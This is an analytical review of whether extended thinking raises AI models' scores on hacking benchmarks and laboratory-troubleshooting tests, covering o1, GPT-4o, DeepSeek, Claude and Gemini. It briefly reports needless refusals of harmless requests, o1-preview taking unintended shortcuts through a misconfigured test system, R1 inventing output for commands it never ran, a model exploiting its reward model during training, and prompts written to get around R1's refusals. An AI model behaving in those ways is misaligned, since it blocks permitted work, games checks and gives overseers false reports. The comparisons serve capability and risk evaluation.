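Mayoral-Vilches lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 29.2%, also without extended thinking, although Opus 5.5 rejects any request to disable it, according to Anthropic's documentation. Whatever setting the run used, the score is strangely low, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge it attempted in Anthropic's own tests. Refusals, the five-step limit or trouble with the scaffold may have lowered it. Mayoral-Vilches traced the poor score of another model, Kolibri-1, partly to the program that reads the model's answers. If factors other than skill can lower scores this much, they could distort the ranking and also hide a benefit from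 thinking.

Alias Robotics ran a smaller on/off comparison on defensive work. Its 4-billion-parameter model, alias3-micro, tried to answer 84 questions about security incidents by searching a database of logs. The company gave it up to 256 output tokens without thinking and up to 1,536 with it. With all the logs available, the model answered 26 questions correctly without thinking and 30 with it. When the company removed the ready-made security alerts, leaving only the raw logs, it answered 10 correctly without thinking and 5 with it.

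The model's main problem was that it often failed to finish. With thinking on and all the logs available, it gave a valid final answer to only 34 of the 84 questions, but 30 of those were right. In the short-answer run, it gave 68 valid answers, of which 26 were right. It probably finished the easier questions, so thinking didn't necessarily make it that much more accurate. Still, it seems more likely that the model ran out of tokens than that it reasoned badly.

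### How much room did the tasks leave?

Thinking can change a score only on tasks that the model could solve but doesn't already solve reliably. Many CyberGym tasks were outside that range. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of tasks whose known solution was shorter than 10 bytes, but only about 10% to 15% of those whose known solution was longer than 100 bytes, which make up two-thirds of the benchmark. A long solution usually means that the program requires input in a complicated file format, which the agent must get right before it can reach the bug.

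Many of these tasks were probably too hard for Claude Sonnet 4 in either mode, which would limit how much thinking could help. But GPT-5 solved 43 more of the same 300 tasks at high effort than at minimal effort, so more thinking helped at least one model on a good number of them. Difficulty can explain part of Claude's small gain, and more of Qwen3-235B's, since Qwen scored close to zero in both modes.

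This explanation works less well for Cybench, where both models solved a little over half of the subtasks and left more than 70 unsolved. The test's format is a more likely explanation. Thinking should help most with planning, and the model has much less to plan when guided questions set out what to find next. The step limit may also matter. If a subtask needs eight commands that the model can't combine, a model limited to five steps will fail however well it plans.

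An older series of tests loosely supports the point about steps. Alias Robotics previously let models attempt whole Cybench challenges, with up to 300 interactions and three tries. Its alias3 model solved 28 of 33 under those rules, and the company switched to subtasks because the best models were getting too close to the maximum score. The newer format keeps scores away from the maximum partly by limiting how much work the agent can do, but one would expect thinking to help most on long tasks.

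### Does running the code replace thinking?

If trial and error can replace thinking, extra thinking should help most when an agent gets no feedback. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. It gave agents 60 tasks from 16 C and C++ programs. Each task was to write an input that made the program take a particular branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in its code. CyberGym requires much the same skill, but its agents must also trigger a bug.

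Agents did the tasks in two versions. In one, they had the source code but could not check how close an input came to the target. In the other, they could test an input and get a score for how close it came. The team then ran GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, at three levels of reasoning effort in both versions.

| GLM-5.1's reasoning effort | Solved with feedback (%) | Solved without feedback (%) |
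|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 3.3 |
| High | 38.3 | 18.3 |

The model solved eight more tasks at high effort than at low effort when it had feedback, and seven more when it didn't. By that measure, feedback didn't replace thinking at all. But effort made a larger relative difference without feedback, nearly tripling the score, compared with an increase of about half with feedback. The numbers are too small to tell which comparison better describes the effect. The model had only one attempt at each task, and without feedback it scored slightly lower at medium effort than at low.

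However, feedback helped more than higher effort did. GLM-5.1 solved more tasks at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. Across seven models at their default settings, feedback raised the average score from 19.3% to 36.4%.

Shi and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. With feedback, GLM-5.1 reached the right function on 47 of the 60 tasks at low effort and 46 at high effort. Once there, it satisfied the branch condition 32% of the time at low effort and 50% at high effort. Without feedback, those rates were 12% and 30%. More thinking helped the model work out exactly what the input had to contain, but did little to help it find the right place in the code. Feedback helped the seven models with both.

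Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the best model in the study, needed feedback least. It solved 50% of the tasks from the source code alone and 55% with feedback, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 8.3% to 35%. A strong enough model can apparently substitute reasoning about the code for much of the trial and error that a weaker one needs. But every model in this comparison ran at its default effort, so the difference could reflect general skill as much as the amount of thinking.

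*RUSTMIZAN* (2026), a benchmark of memory-safety flaws in Rust software, found no benefit from more effort. Its developers ran Claude Opus 5 at low and high effort on 95 vulnerable pieces of code. The agent could read the files, compile the code and run commands, and had to name the vulnerable lines. The developers scored its answers with F1, which rewards finding the right lines and penalizes flagging wrong ones. Opus 5 scored 39.9 at low effort and 39.7 at high effort. The 95% interval for the change runs from −6.0 to +5.1 points, so a gain like the Claude models' on CyberGym is still possible, but one as large as GPT-5's is not.

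Opus 5 may already have done most of the thinking it needed at low effort, which would explain this flat result. This is a guess, because the developers didn't test Opus 5 with thinking off. Feedback is a poor explanation because, although the agent could run the code, it wasn't told whether it had picked the right line and, according to its instructions, had no tools for detecting memory errors.

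*RUSTMIZAN* separately compared agents that had a command line with models that received all the code at once and answered in a single response. Three of four models did better as agents, but GPT 5.4 did slightly worse, naming a correct function in 46.3% of cases as an agent and 50.5% in a single response. Badly formatted or cut-off answers also lowered the single-response scores, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were unusable for these reasons. A command line doesn't reliably make up for a lack of thinking, or of anything else, when the agent can't learn much about the problem from the results of its commands.

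Thinking made no measurable difference on Cybench, where agents had only five steps and so got very little feedback. This also counts against the idea that feedback replaces thinking. If it did, thinking should have been especially useful there.

### Reasoning outside the thinking block

A simpler explanation is that these agents kept reasoning when thinking was off. OpenHands, the scaffold in the CyberGym comparison, includes a "think" tool that prompts the model to review its progress and plan the next steps. The Cybench scaffold uses ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a pattern in which the model writes a few lines of reasoning before each command. In both tests, the model could therefore still reason in its ordinary output with thinking off. If a few lines per step are enough for most tasks, a separate thinking block will add little.

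GPT-5 is again the exception, since it also ran in OpenHands but still did badly at minimal effort. A model with a "think" tool may not use it, or may write too little in it to help. Counting how often each model used the tool in each mode would help explain the difference.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports no cyber tests with thinking off, but it does give refusal results for both modes. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the model needlessly refused harmless or borderline requests 45% less often with thinking off, but only 31% less often with thinking on. A model that refuses a hacking exercise scores zero on it, so if the model also refused more often with thinking on in CyberGym, this would have hidden part of the benefit of thinking. Those requests were ordinary chat prompts, though, and an agent working on an authorized exercise may behave differently.

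Anthropic's more recent headline scores come from runs with thinking off. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists the settings as no thinking, default effort and a "think" tool. Under those settings, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, each on the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 89%. On the full benchmark from Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Sonnet 4.6 65%, Opus 4.6 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

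Anthropic's choice to turn extended thinking off is weak evidence that it adds little once a model has a "think" tool, since a company that wanted its model's best score would normally leave thinking on if it made a large difference. Cost, or a wish to keep scores comparable across models, could explain the choice just as well. The scores do show that the newer models can do most of CyberGym without extended thinking. Anthropic's best models also solve every ordinary Cybench challenge without it, so those challenges can no longer show a benefit from thinking in these models.

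Most of these results concern finding a bug or triggering it. *ExploitGym* gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, and the agent must build the attack. The targets are ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. The two strongest set-ups used Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks, respectively. Building an attack usually takes more planning than causing a crash, and scores below 20% leave plenty of room to improve, so thinking could matter considerably more there than it did for the Claude models on CyberGym.

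## What do DeepSeek-V3 versus R1 and the Gemini thinking modes add?

DeepSeek's models add some evidence about hacking and very little about biology, and Gemini adds a single score with nothing to compare it to. None of the tests below ran the same DeepSeek or Gemini model on hacking or biology tasks both with thinking fully on and with it fully off. Comparing V3 with R1 is a poor substitute, because DeepSeek trained them differently from the same base model. On a set of agent tasks that included cyberattacks, R1 did barely better than V3. A later version of R1 did far better at hacking than the first, although both versions think.

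### From V3's base to R1

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from this base model, then started from the same base again to train R1. R1's training began with readable examples, some of them generated by R1-Zero, and then used reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for keeping the thinking in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems but made its thinking easier to read.

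DeepSeek then ran a much larger round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, DeepSeek started this round from V3-Base again, not from the model it had just trained. The earlier stages therefore affected R1 only through the examples they helped produce.

The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, but for general requests it used reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people would prefer or consider safe. It used the preference rewards only for the final 400 steps because it found that with more steps the model learned to exploit the reward model.

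The V3 chat model was trained from the same base model as R1, but with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also had some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into V3 by training it on that model's outputs, which notably improved V3's reasoning.

A gap in scores between V3 and R1 could come from the fine-tuning examples, the rewards, the safety training or the thinking itself. The gap may also understate how much learning to reason contributed, because V3 had already learned some of R1's behavior.

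### R1's small lead on agent tasks

METR, an independent evaluator, tested the original DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on tasks that an agent completes at a command line. It published *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) in February and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) in March, before DeepSeek released the updated versions, V3-0324 and R1-0528.

R1's 76 tasks focused on cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. METR had timed human experts on most of them, so it could estimate the length of task, in human expert time, that each model would complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was slightly under 33 minutes for V3 and slightly over 35 for R1. METR found it striking that thinking had helped so little.

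METR doesn't give a separate score for the cyberattack tasks, so R1 could have improved at hacking and got worse at other tasks. The scaffold also prompted R1 at every step for a plan, then six possible commands, then ratings of those commands. If V3 ran in a similar scaffold, it was also reasoning in its ordinary output, so a separate thinking block had less to add. METR also removed R1's earlier thinking from the conversation history, so the model couldn't refer back to it. This was one of several changes that together improved R1's results on practice tasks, so it probably did no harm overall.

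R1 had other problems that thinking didn't fix. It sometimes made up output for commands it hadn't run, and it often failed to repair its own code over several attempts. METR suspected that some basic training in agent work would help R1 considerably.

### A better R1 without a change of mode

Later US government tests fit METR's suspicion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested several DeepSeek models on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, in which an agent attacks web applications with real, publicly known flaws. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) lists the DeepSeek models' scores together.

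| Model | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |

R1-0528, the May 2025 update, scored almost 19 points higher than the original R1 on Cybench, more than doubling its score. Both are thinking models, so switching thinking on can't explain the difference. The update may think for longer, but better training seems at least as likely an explanation, given how badly the original handled tools. The rise is also much larger than the gain from thinking on CyberGym, a different test, for any model run with thinking both on and off.

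We can't use the table to compare V3 with R1, because it leaves out the original V3. V3.1 can run with thinking on or off, and the table doesn't show which mode CAISI used.

### One model with both modes

DeepSeek merged the two lines in V3.1, released in August 2025. It advertised the model as "one model, two modes", with a button in its chat app to switch between them. According to DeepSeek's model page, the chat template selects the mode, much as it does for Qwen3. From then on, outside testers could compare the same weights with thinking on and off. V3.1 with thinking off still differs from the old V3, because DeepSeek extended the base model's pretraining by 840 billion tokens and then trained it again for tool use and agent tasks.

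DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in April 2026, has three thinking settings: Non-think, High and Max. The chat templates reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) show that the newer V4.1-Flash can run without thinking or with an effort level from 1 to 100, which the template writes into the system prompt. V4-Pro defaults to thinking at high effort, according to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

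CAISI tested V4 Pro on hacking, but only with maximum thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports a score of 32% on 285 difficult CTF challenges, estimated from results on a subset. Without a Non-think run, we don't know how much of that score depended on thinking.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares thinking and non-thinking modes, but not on hacking or hazardous biology. Its coding tests are the closest evidence on hacking ability.

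| Test (V4-Pro) | What the model does | Non-think (%) | High (%) | Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Solves self-contained programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Works at a command line | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes problems in real software | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixes harder problems in real software | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
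| SimpleQA-Verified | Answers short factual questions | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Going from Non-think to High raised V4-Pro's score by 33 points on self-contained problems but by only 2 to 6 points on the three agent tests. R1's gains over V3 followed nearly the same pattern. METR, citing DeepSeek's figures, put R1's lead at 30 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. V4 uses the same weights in every mode, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing two differently trained models.

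Hacking agents work much more like the agents in the middle three rows than like a model answering a programming puzzle, so thinking would probably give them a modest gain too. That fits the Claude and Qwen results on CyberGym but doesn't explain GPT-5's. The expectation is also inferred from ordinary software work, and finding a way to break a program may take more planning than repairing one.

The gain on LiveCodeBench may also be somewhat inflated. On its knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek gave the model a context window of 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode and 128,000 at High, so some Non-think answers may have run out of space. On the coding-agent tests, it applied the same limits of 512,000 tokens and 500 steps to the whole V4 series.

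DeepSeek also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 30 tasks from its own engineers' daily work. Opus passed 70% in its ordinary mode and 73% with thinking, a difference of one task.

Whether thinking helps an agent may depend on how the scaffold returns command results. If V4 calls tools in the standard way, it keeps all its earlier thinking for the rest of the task. Some scaffolds instead send each result as a user message, and V4 may then lose its earlier thinking with every new message. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends Non-think mode for such scaffolds. The CyberGym team probably used a scaffold of this kind for the Claude models, so V4 might show little benefit from thinking in the same setup, even if it could benefit more in others.

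### More thinking on real hacking tasks

The one direct test of a hybrid DeepSeek model on hacking at two levels of thinking produced contradictory results. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) mainly tests whether models altered to refuse less are better at security work. It also includes a side experiment that ran the unaltered V4.1-Flash at high and at maximum effort, once per task.

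On CVE-Bench, the model solved 17 of 78 tasks at high effort and 22 at maximum. At maximum, it solved eight tasks it had failed at high effort and failed three it had solved. The 95% interval for the change runs from −2.6 to +15.4 percentage points. On 20 CyberGym tasks, it solved six at high effort and none at maximum. If effort made no difference, a change that lopsided would happen about 3% of the time, but this was one of many comparisons in the study.

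The CyberGym runs had a 20-minute time limit. A model that thinks at length before each command may have run out of time, so the fall could be due to the limit rather than worse reasoning. Zabihi and Pelaseyed don't test this explanation.

The model's CVE-Bench score at high effort rose from 17 tasks to 24 when the system prompt included a short note saying that the model was in an isolated sandbox for an authorized evaluation. That gain is slightly larger than the one from maximum effort, and both could be due to chance.

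The set-up made a much bigger difference on CyberGym. In the main experiment, V4.1-Flash solved 17 of 120 tasks at high effort. In separate results from commercial providers, which Zabihi and Pelaseyed matched to the same 120 tasks, a model sold under the same name solved 64. The providers' runs used a different scaffold, allowed three attempts at an answer and may have used a different version of the model. The gap is 39 percentage points, so comparing a thinking-off score from one evaluator with a thinking-on score from another would be close to meaningless.

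### Virology and laboratory protocols

The biology evidence covers R1 but not V3. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI compared its own open-weight models with R1-0528 on virology and on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. None of these models reached the median expert's 42% on a version of ProtocolQA with written answers, or the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench. R1-0528 evidently didn't match experienced scientists even with thinking, but without results from V3 or a run with thinking off, we can't tell whether thinking helped.

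Even the comparison with OpenAI's models used different test conditions. They could browse the web on the long-form biological-risk questions, while R1 could not and needed special prompts to get around its refusals. SecureBio let R1-0528 browse in a separate test for OpenAI, but the browsing software added some uncertainty to the results.

V4's scores on short factual questions are more useful here, since thinking might help with biology partly by helping a model recall facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, V4-Pro gained almost nothing at High but 13 points at Max. The smaller V4-Flash rose from 23.1% to 28.9% at High and 34.1% at Max. These gains support the idea that long thinking can help a model recall facts, although the questions aren't about laboratory work.

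### Gemini's missing half

Only some of the Gemini comparisons concern a single model. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a separate experimental model, so comparing it with 2.0 Flash involves two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a hybrid model, and developers can turn its thinking off by setting the thinking budget to zero. Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, builds on models that already think, so comparing it with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro would measure the effect of more thinking, and possibly of extra training, but not the effect of turning thinking on.

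Wang and colleagues report results for Gemini 2.5 Flash only with thinking off. That leaves no comparison of the same Gemini model with thinking on and off, in either hacking or biology. Running 2.5 Flash with thinking on, using the same 300 CyberGym tasks and the same scaffold, would provide the comparison for hacking.

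## How much better than GPT-4o was o1 at hacking and laboratory troubleshooting?

o1 beat GPT-4o at both hacking and laboratory troubleshooting, but the size of its lead varies a great deal from test to test. US government testers ran both models on the same 40 hacking challenges under the same rules, and o1 solved 18 while GPT-4o solved 11. In OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests, o1 led by 8 to 18 percentage points wherever the company gave a figure. OpenAI's hacking scores for the two models come from different set-ups, so they show the direction of the gap better than its size.

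The o1 models were the first that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI (2024) published the first *OpenAI o1 System Card* in September, alongside an early release called o1-preview. OpenAI (2024) published the second in December, and it covers o1 itself.

### Hacking scores from three cards

OpenAI tested o1 on more than 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The model had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4o's scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024.

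| Model | Card | Attempts | Tool rounds | High school (%) | College (%) | Professional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August | 10 | 30 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| o1-preview, near-final | September | 12 | 60 | 26.7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| o1-preview, final | September | 12 | 60 | 43.0 | 0 | 7.3 |
| o1-preview | December | 12 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 16 |
| o1, near-final | December | 12 | 60 | 46 | 13 | 13 |

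At face value, o1 beat GPT-4o by 27, 13 and 12 points. But GPT-4o was given fewer attempts, half as many rounds of tool use, and a different set of 172 tasks. OpenAI plotted GPT-4o beside o1-preview in September, but the bars aren't labeled with numbers.

A bigger problem is that the scores for the final version of o1-preview rose between the September and December cards, though the model hadn't changed. They rose by 7 points on the high-school challenges, 25 on the college ones and almost 9 on the professional ones. OpenAI says the results "differ slightly" because it updated its evaluation method, but that understates the differences, and it doesn't describe the update.

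In September, the final o1-preview had led GPT-4o's August scores by 24 points on the high-school challenges, and by zero and about 6 points at the two harder levels. At those harder levels, changing the method moved o1-preview's score by more than the apparent gap between the two models. The lead was larger than the effect of the method change only on the high-school challenges, which OpenAI didn't use to assess risk and for which it had relaxed its rule that a challenge must need a non-trivial attack.

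Even that 24-point lead isn't all due to thinking. The near-final o1-preview could already think, but it led GPT-4o by only 8 points on the high-school challenges. The last part of training added the other 16.

OpenAI later cautioned in its *Deep research System Card* that its published scores for o1 and GPT-4o might be too low because it had run the models on older versions of the challenges. It had since fixed startup problems and other bugs in under 10% of the challenges, according to its *o3-mini System Card*, so the fixes probably don't account for much of the gap.

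Some of o1-preview's successes also didn't involve the kind of hacking the challenges were meant to test. Most of the solutions OpenAI identified in September were shortcuts the contest organizers hadn't foreseen. In one case, the target system failed to start, and the model recovered the flag through a misconfigured part of the test system instead. OpenAI saw none of this behavior from o1 in December.

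OpenAI did see signs that reasoning helped. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-preview was better at breaking a task into parts, choosing a strategy and revising a plan that had failed. One would expect thinking to improve these skills, but OpenAI gave no count of how often they decided the outcome.

o1 itself scored below o1-preview at every level. OpenAI mostly put this down to o1-preview being better at following instructions, which is a reminder that a CTF score measures more than hacking skill.

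### The joint government test

The cleanest comparison of o1 and GPT-4o at hacking comes from the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, which tested o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute, since renamed CAISI, ran five models on the 40 challenges in Cybench. Each model had ten attempts per challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call per message.

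| Model | Average success per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| o1-preview | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 26.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 27.5 |

o1 solved all 11 of the challenges that GPT-4o solved, plus seven more. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 64 tries, so o1's lead is probably real. It is less clear that thinking produced it. o1-preview, which also thinks, solved only three more challenges than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which has no thinking mode, solved as many as o1-preview and succeeded on more of its attempts. More than half of o1's lead over GPT-4o therefore opened up between two models that both think.

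The extra challenges o1 solved included three that no other model solved, all involving cryptography. It solved one on every attempt, another on three of ten attempts, and the third only once. Cryptography challenges often depend on mathematics, which suits a model trained to reason at length. o1 also kept solving challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

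The UK institute's results were less favorable to o1. It used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them. At the level of a technical person without security training, o1 solved 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) solved 90%. At the next level, for someone with one to three years in the field, o1 solved 36% and Sonnet solved 46%. The joint report's opening list also gives o1 46% at this level, but its results section and the institutes' online summary both give 36%. The online summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes o1 as largely on par with the comparison models except in cryptography.

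The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but expected that a version better suited to tools might score higher. This could help explain why o1 scored higher than o1-preview on Cybench but lower in OpenAI's own tests, since both results may depend on how well each scaffold suited each model.

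### Five troubleshooting tests

OpenAI's laboratory results are easier to compare because the December card reports o1's gain over GPT-4o test by test.

| Test | Format | Questions | o1's score | Gain over GPT-4o (points) | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice, with images | 350 | 59% | 18 | 40% on average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answer | 108 | About 24% | 8 (6 before safety training) | Median expert 42%; consensus 57% |
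| BioLP-Bench | Short written answer | 800, from 11 protocols | 33–34% (o1-preview 36%) | 13 to 16, including o1-preview | Average expert 38.4% |
| Tacit-knowledge brainstorming | Open-ended | 50 | Not stated | At least 11 | None |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Not stated | Between 57% and 80% | "Non-trivial" | Median expert 57%; consensus 80% |

o1's largest gain over GPT-4o was on the virology test, which also provides the strongest evidence of improvement. SecureBio wrote the questions, and OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. GPT-4o scored about 41%, roughly level with the human average, and o1 scored 18 points higher. With 350 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

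The smallest stated gain was on open-ended ProtocolQA, where o1 scored 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, or about nine more correct answers out of 108. OpenAI made the test by removing the answer choices from multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols, so the model had to propose its own fix. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, and o1 scored far below their median.

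Giving the models answer choices seems to have widened the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview a lot. In September, OpenAI had run the multiple-choice version, taking each model's most common answer over 32 tries. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, the near-final o1-preview 73.1% and the final version 81%. The gap was 16 to 24 points when the models had the choices and 8 points when they had to write an answer.

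Thinking may make a model better at ruling out wrong answers, which helps less when a question isn't multiple choice. Taking the most common of 32 answers could also have widened the gap, because a model that only slightly favors the right answer will then choose it reliably. In a related result, o1 and most of the other models scored lower when the US institute removed the answer choices from some of LAB-Bench's DNA and protein questions.

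On BioLP-Bench, o1's gain over GPT-4o was nearly twice as large as on open-ended ProtocolQA, a similar test. GPT-4o scored about 20%, and both versions of o1 came within about 5 points of the average expert. The 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, so a model that happens to be strong on a few of those protocols could gain on dozens of questions at once. This makes the result less certain than the number of questions suggests.

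The tacit-knowledge brainstorming test used problems that virologists and molecular biologists had solved in their own careers by methods not widely known. An 11-point gain on its 50 questions is a difference of five or six questions. OpenAI treated the test as background because answers were graded against an ideal response.

The multiple-choice tacit-knowledge test covers details that are obscure to anyone outside the field, and o1-preview barely outscored GPT-4o on it, if at all. In September, GPT-4o and the safety-trained o1-preview both scored 66.7%. Before safety training, o1-preview scored 69.1%, but GPT-4o had scored 69% in August, when OpenAI took the most common of 10 answers instead of 32. In December, OpenAI described the o1 models as "non-trivially" ahead of GPT-4o.

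The flat September result makes sense if the models had never learned these details, but that explanation fits the brainstorming result less well. Perhaps a model can work out a plausible fix when an open-ended question describes a failed experiment, but can't do the same for a multiple-choice question about an unpublished detail.

On LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios, GPT-4o scored 39.4% in September and o1-preview scored 39.4% or 36.4%, depending on safety training. The test has 33 questions, so the scores differ by at most one answer. The US institute also ran o1 on five parts of LAB-Bench and found it roughly level with the best of the other models. Giving the models software for handling sequences raised scores on DNA and protein questions but barely changed scores on cloning questions.

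### Ordering DNA and other computer tasks

Thinking gave no consistent advantage on the routine computer work that laboratory assistants also do. OpenAI tested agents on three such tasks: running AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures; finding a published genetic sequence in a public database; and ordering DNA from a supplier. It used its own scaffolds and a web browser set-up from Ranger, a testing company.

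o1 succeeded at finding the sequence in 83% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 17% with the Ranger browser. GPT-4o never succeeded in either. In the DNA-ordering task, o1 scored zero in both set-ups and GPT-4o managed 10% with the browser, while GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that doesn't think, succeeded every time. So did o1-mini, a smaller and faster relative of o1. Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o ever got AlphaFold to work, in 10% of runs.

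These results reflect the set-up more than the models' abilities. o1-preview found the sequence every time after safety training and never before it, but safety training is unlikely to have taught it how to search a database. OpenAI also presents the figures as success rates over ten runs, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 17% or 83%.

### What else could have produced the gap?

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in their pretraining data, later training, safety training and how well each test brought out their abilities. OpenAI lists "reasoning data and scientific literature" among the key components of o1's public training data. If GPT-4o was trained on less of either, o1 could have had more knowledge of laboratory science before it was trained to think. o1 also scored higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 47% correct against GPT-4o's 38%. That could be because o1 had more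 knowledge, but thinking can also help a model recall facts.

GPT-4.5 shows how far OpenAI could improve on GPT-4o without o1's kind of thinking. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest language model, with broader knowledge than earlier ones, and reported its scores in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. The laboratory scores for GPT-4o below come from subtracting the gains OpenAI reported.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) |
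|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41 | 56 | 59 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | About 16 | 18 | 24 |
| BioLP-Bench | About 20 | 29 | 33–34 |
| High-school CTF | 19 | 53 | 46 |
| College CTF | 0 | 16 | 13 |
| Professional CTF | 1 | 2 | 13 |

GPT-4.5 came within 3 points of o1 on virology and beat it on the two easier levels of CTF challenges. It therefore made most of o1's 18-point virology gain over GPT-4o, though neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had o1's training in thinking. This doesn't prove that o1's gain came from knowledge, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways, but it does mean that the gain can't simply be credited to thinking.

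The two exceptions were open-ended ProtocolQA and the professional CTF challenges, where GPT-4.5 barely improved on GPT-4o while o1 pulled ahead. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did even better on the professional challenges, at 21%. Thinking is more likely to explain the gains on these two tests than on the others, although o3-mini ran on the repaired challenges and open-ended ProtocolQA has only 108 questions.

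Better training also raised the scores of models that could already think. Deep research, a product built on an early version of OpenAI's o3, solved 47% of the professional challenges without web browsing, while o1 solved 13%. That 34-point gain is nearly three times o1's apparent lead over GPT-4o on the same challenges. Similarly, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored far higher than the first R1 on Cybench.

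Safety training also complicates the comparison, because OpenAI's safety-trained o1 models consistently refused parts of a separate set of long biological-risk questions. But it seems to have done little harm to troubleshooting. On open-ended ProtocolQA, o1 scored 2 points higher after safety training than before, and o3-mini scored 5 points higher. Learning to refuse seems unlikely to make a model better at repairing protocols, so differences of this size probably reflect chance or other changes made in the same stage of training.

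Poor elicitation may have hidden some of o1's ability. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools, which would have held it back in any test that required it to act as an agent. On METR's agent tasks, an early version of o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both used a basic scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than Claude had in the basic one. METR still judged about 70% of o1's remaining failures to be likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

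The o1 in OpenAI's December tests was also a near-final version, and the company warned that the released model might score differently. The final o1-preview scored 8 points higher than its near-final version on multiple-choice ProtocolQA and 16 points higher on the high-school CTF challenges. The released o1 may have improved less, or not at all, but an 8-point lead over GPT-4o is no larger than the difference between those two versions of o1-preview.

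### The same tests in 2026

OpenAI rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity risk and "medium" for chemical and biological risk. By March 2026, it had added safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI still runs capture-the-flag challenges, but it now also uses CVE-Bench and a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whole operations instead of single puzzles.

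Most of the troubleshooting tests are still in use. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* covers virology, open-ended ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge questions and the newer TroubleshootingBench. It doesn't list BioLP-Bench, on which o3-mini had already matched the average expert in January 2025.

Models first caught up with people on the multiple-choice tests. o1 already scored above the human average in virology and above the median expert on tacit knowledge. SecureBio has since assessed a pre-release model that outscored every human expert it was compared with. The model's results on SecureBio's agent tests were less conclusive, partly because it refused so often. One of those tests involves designing proteins with specialized AI tools.

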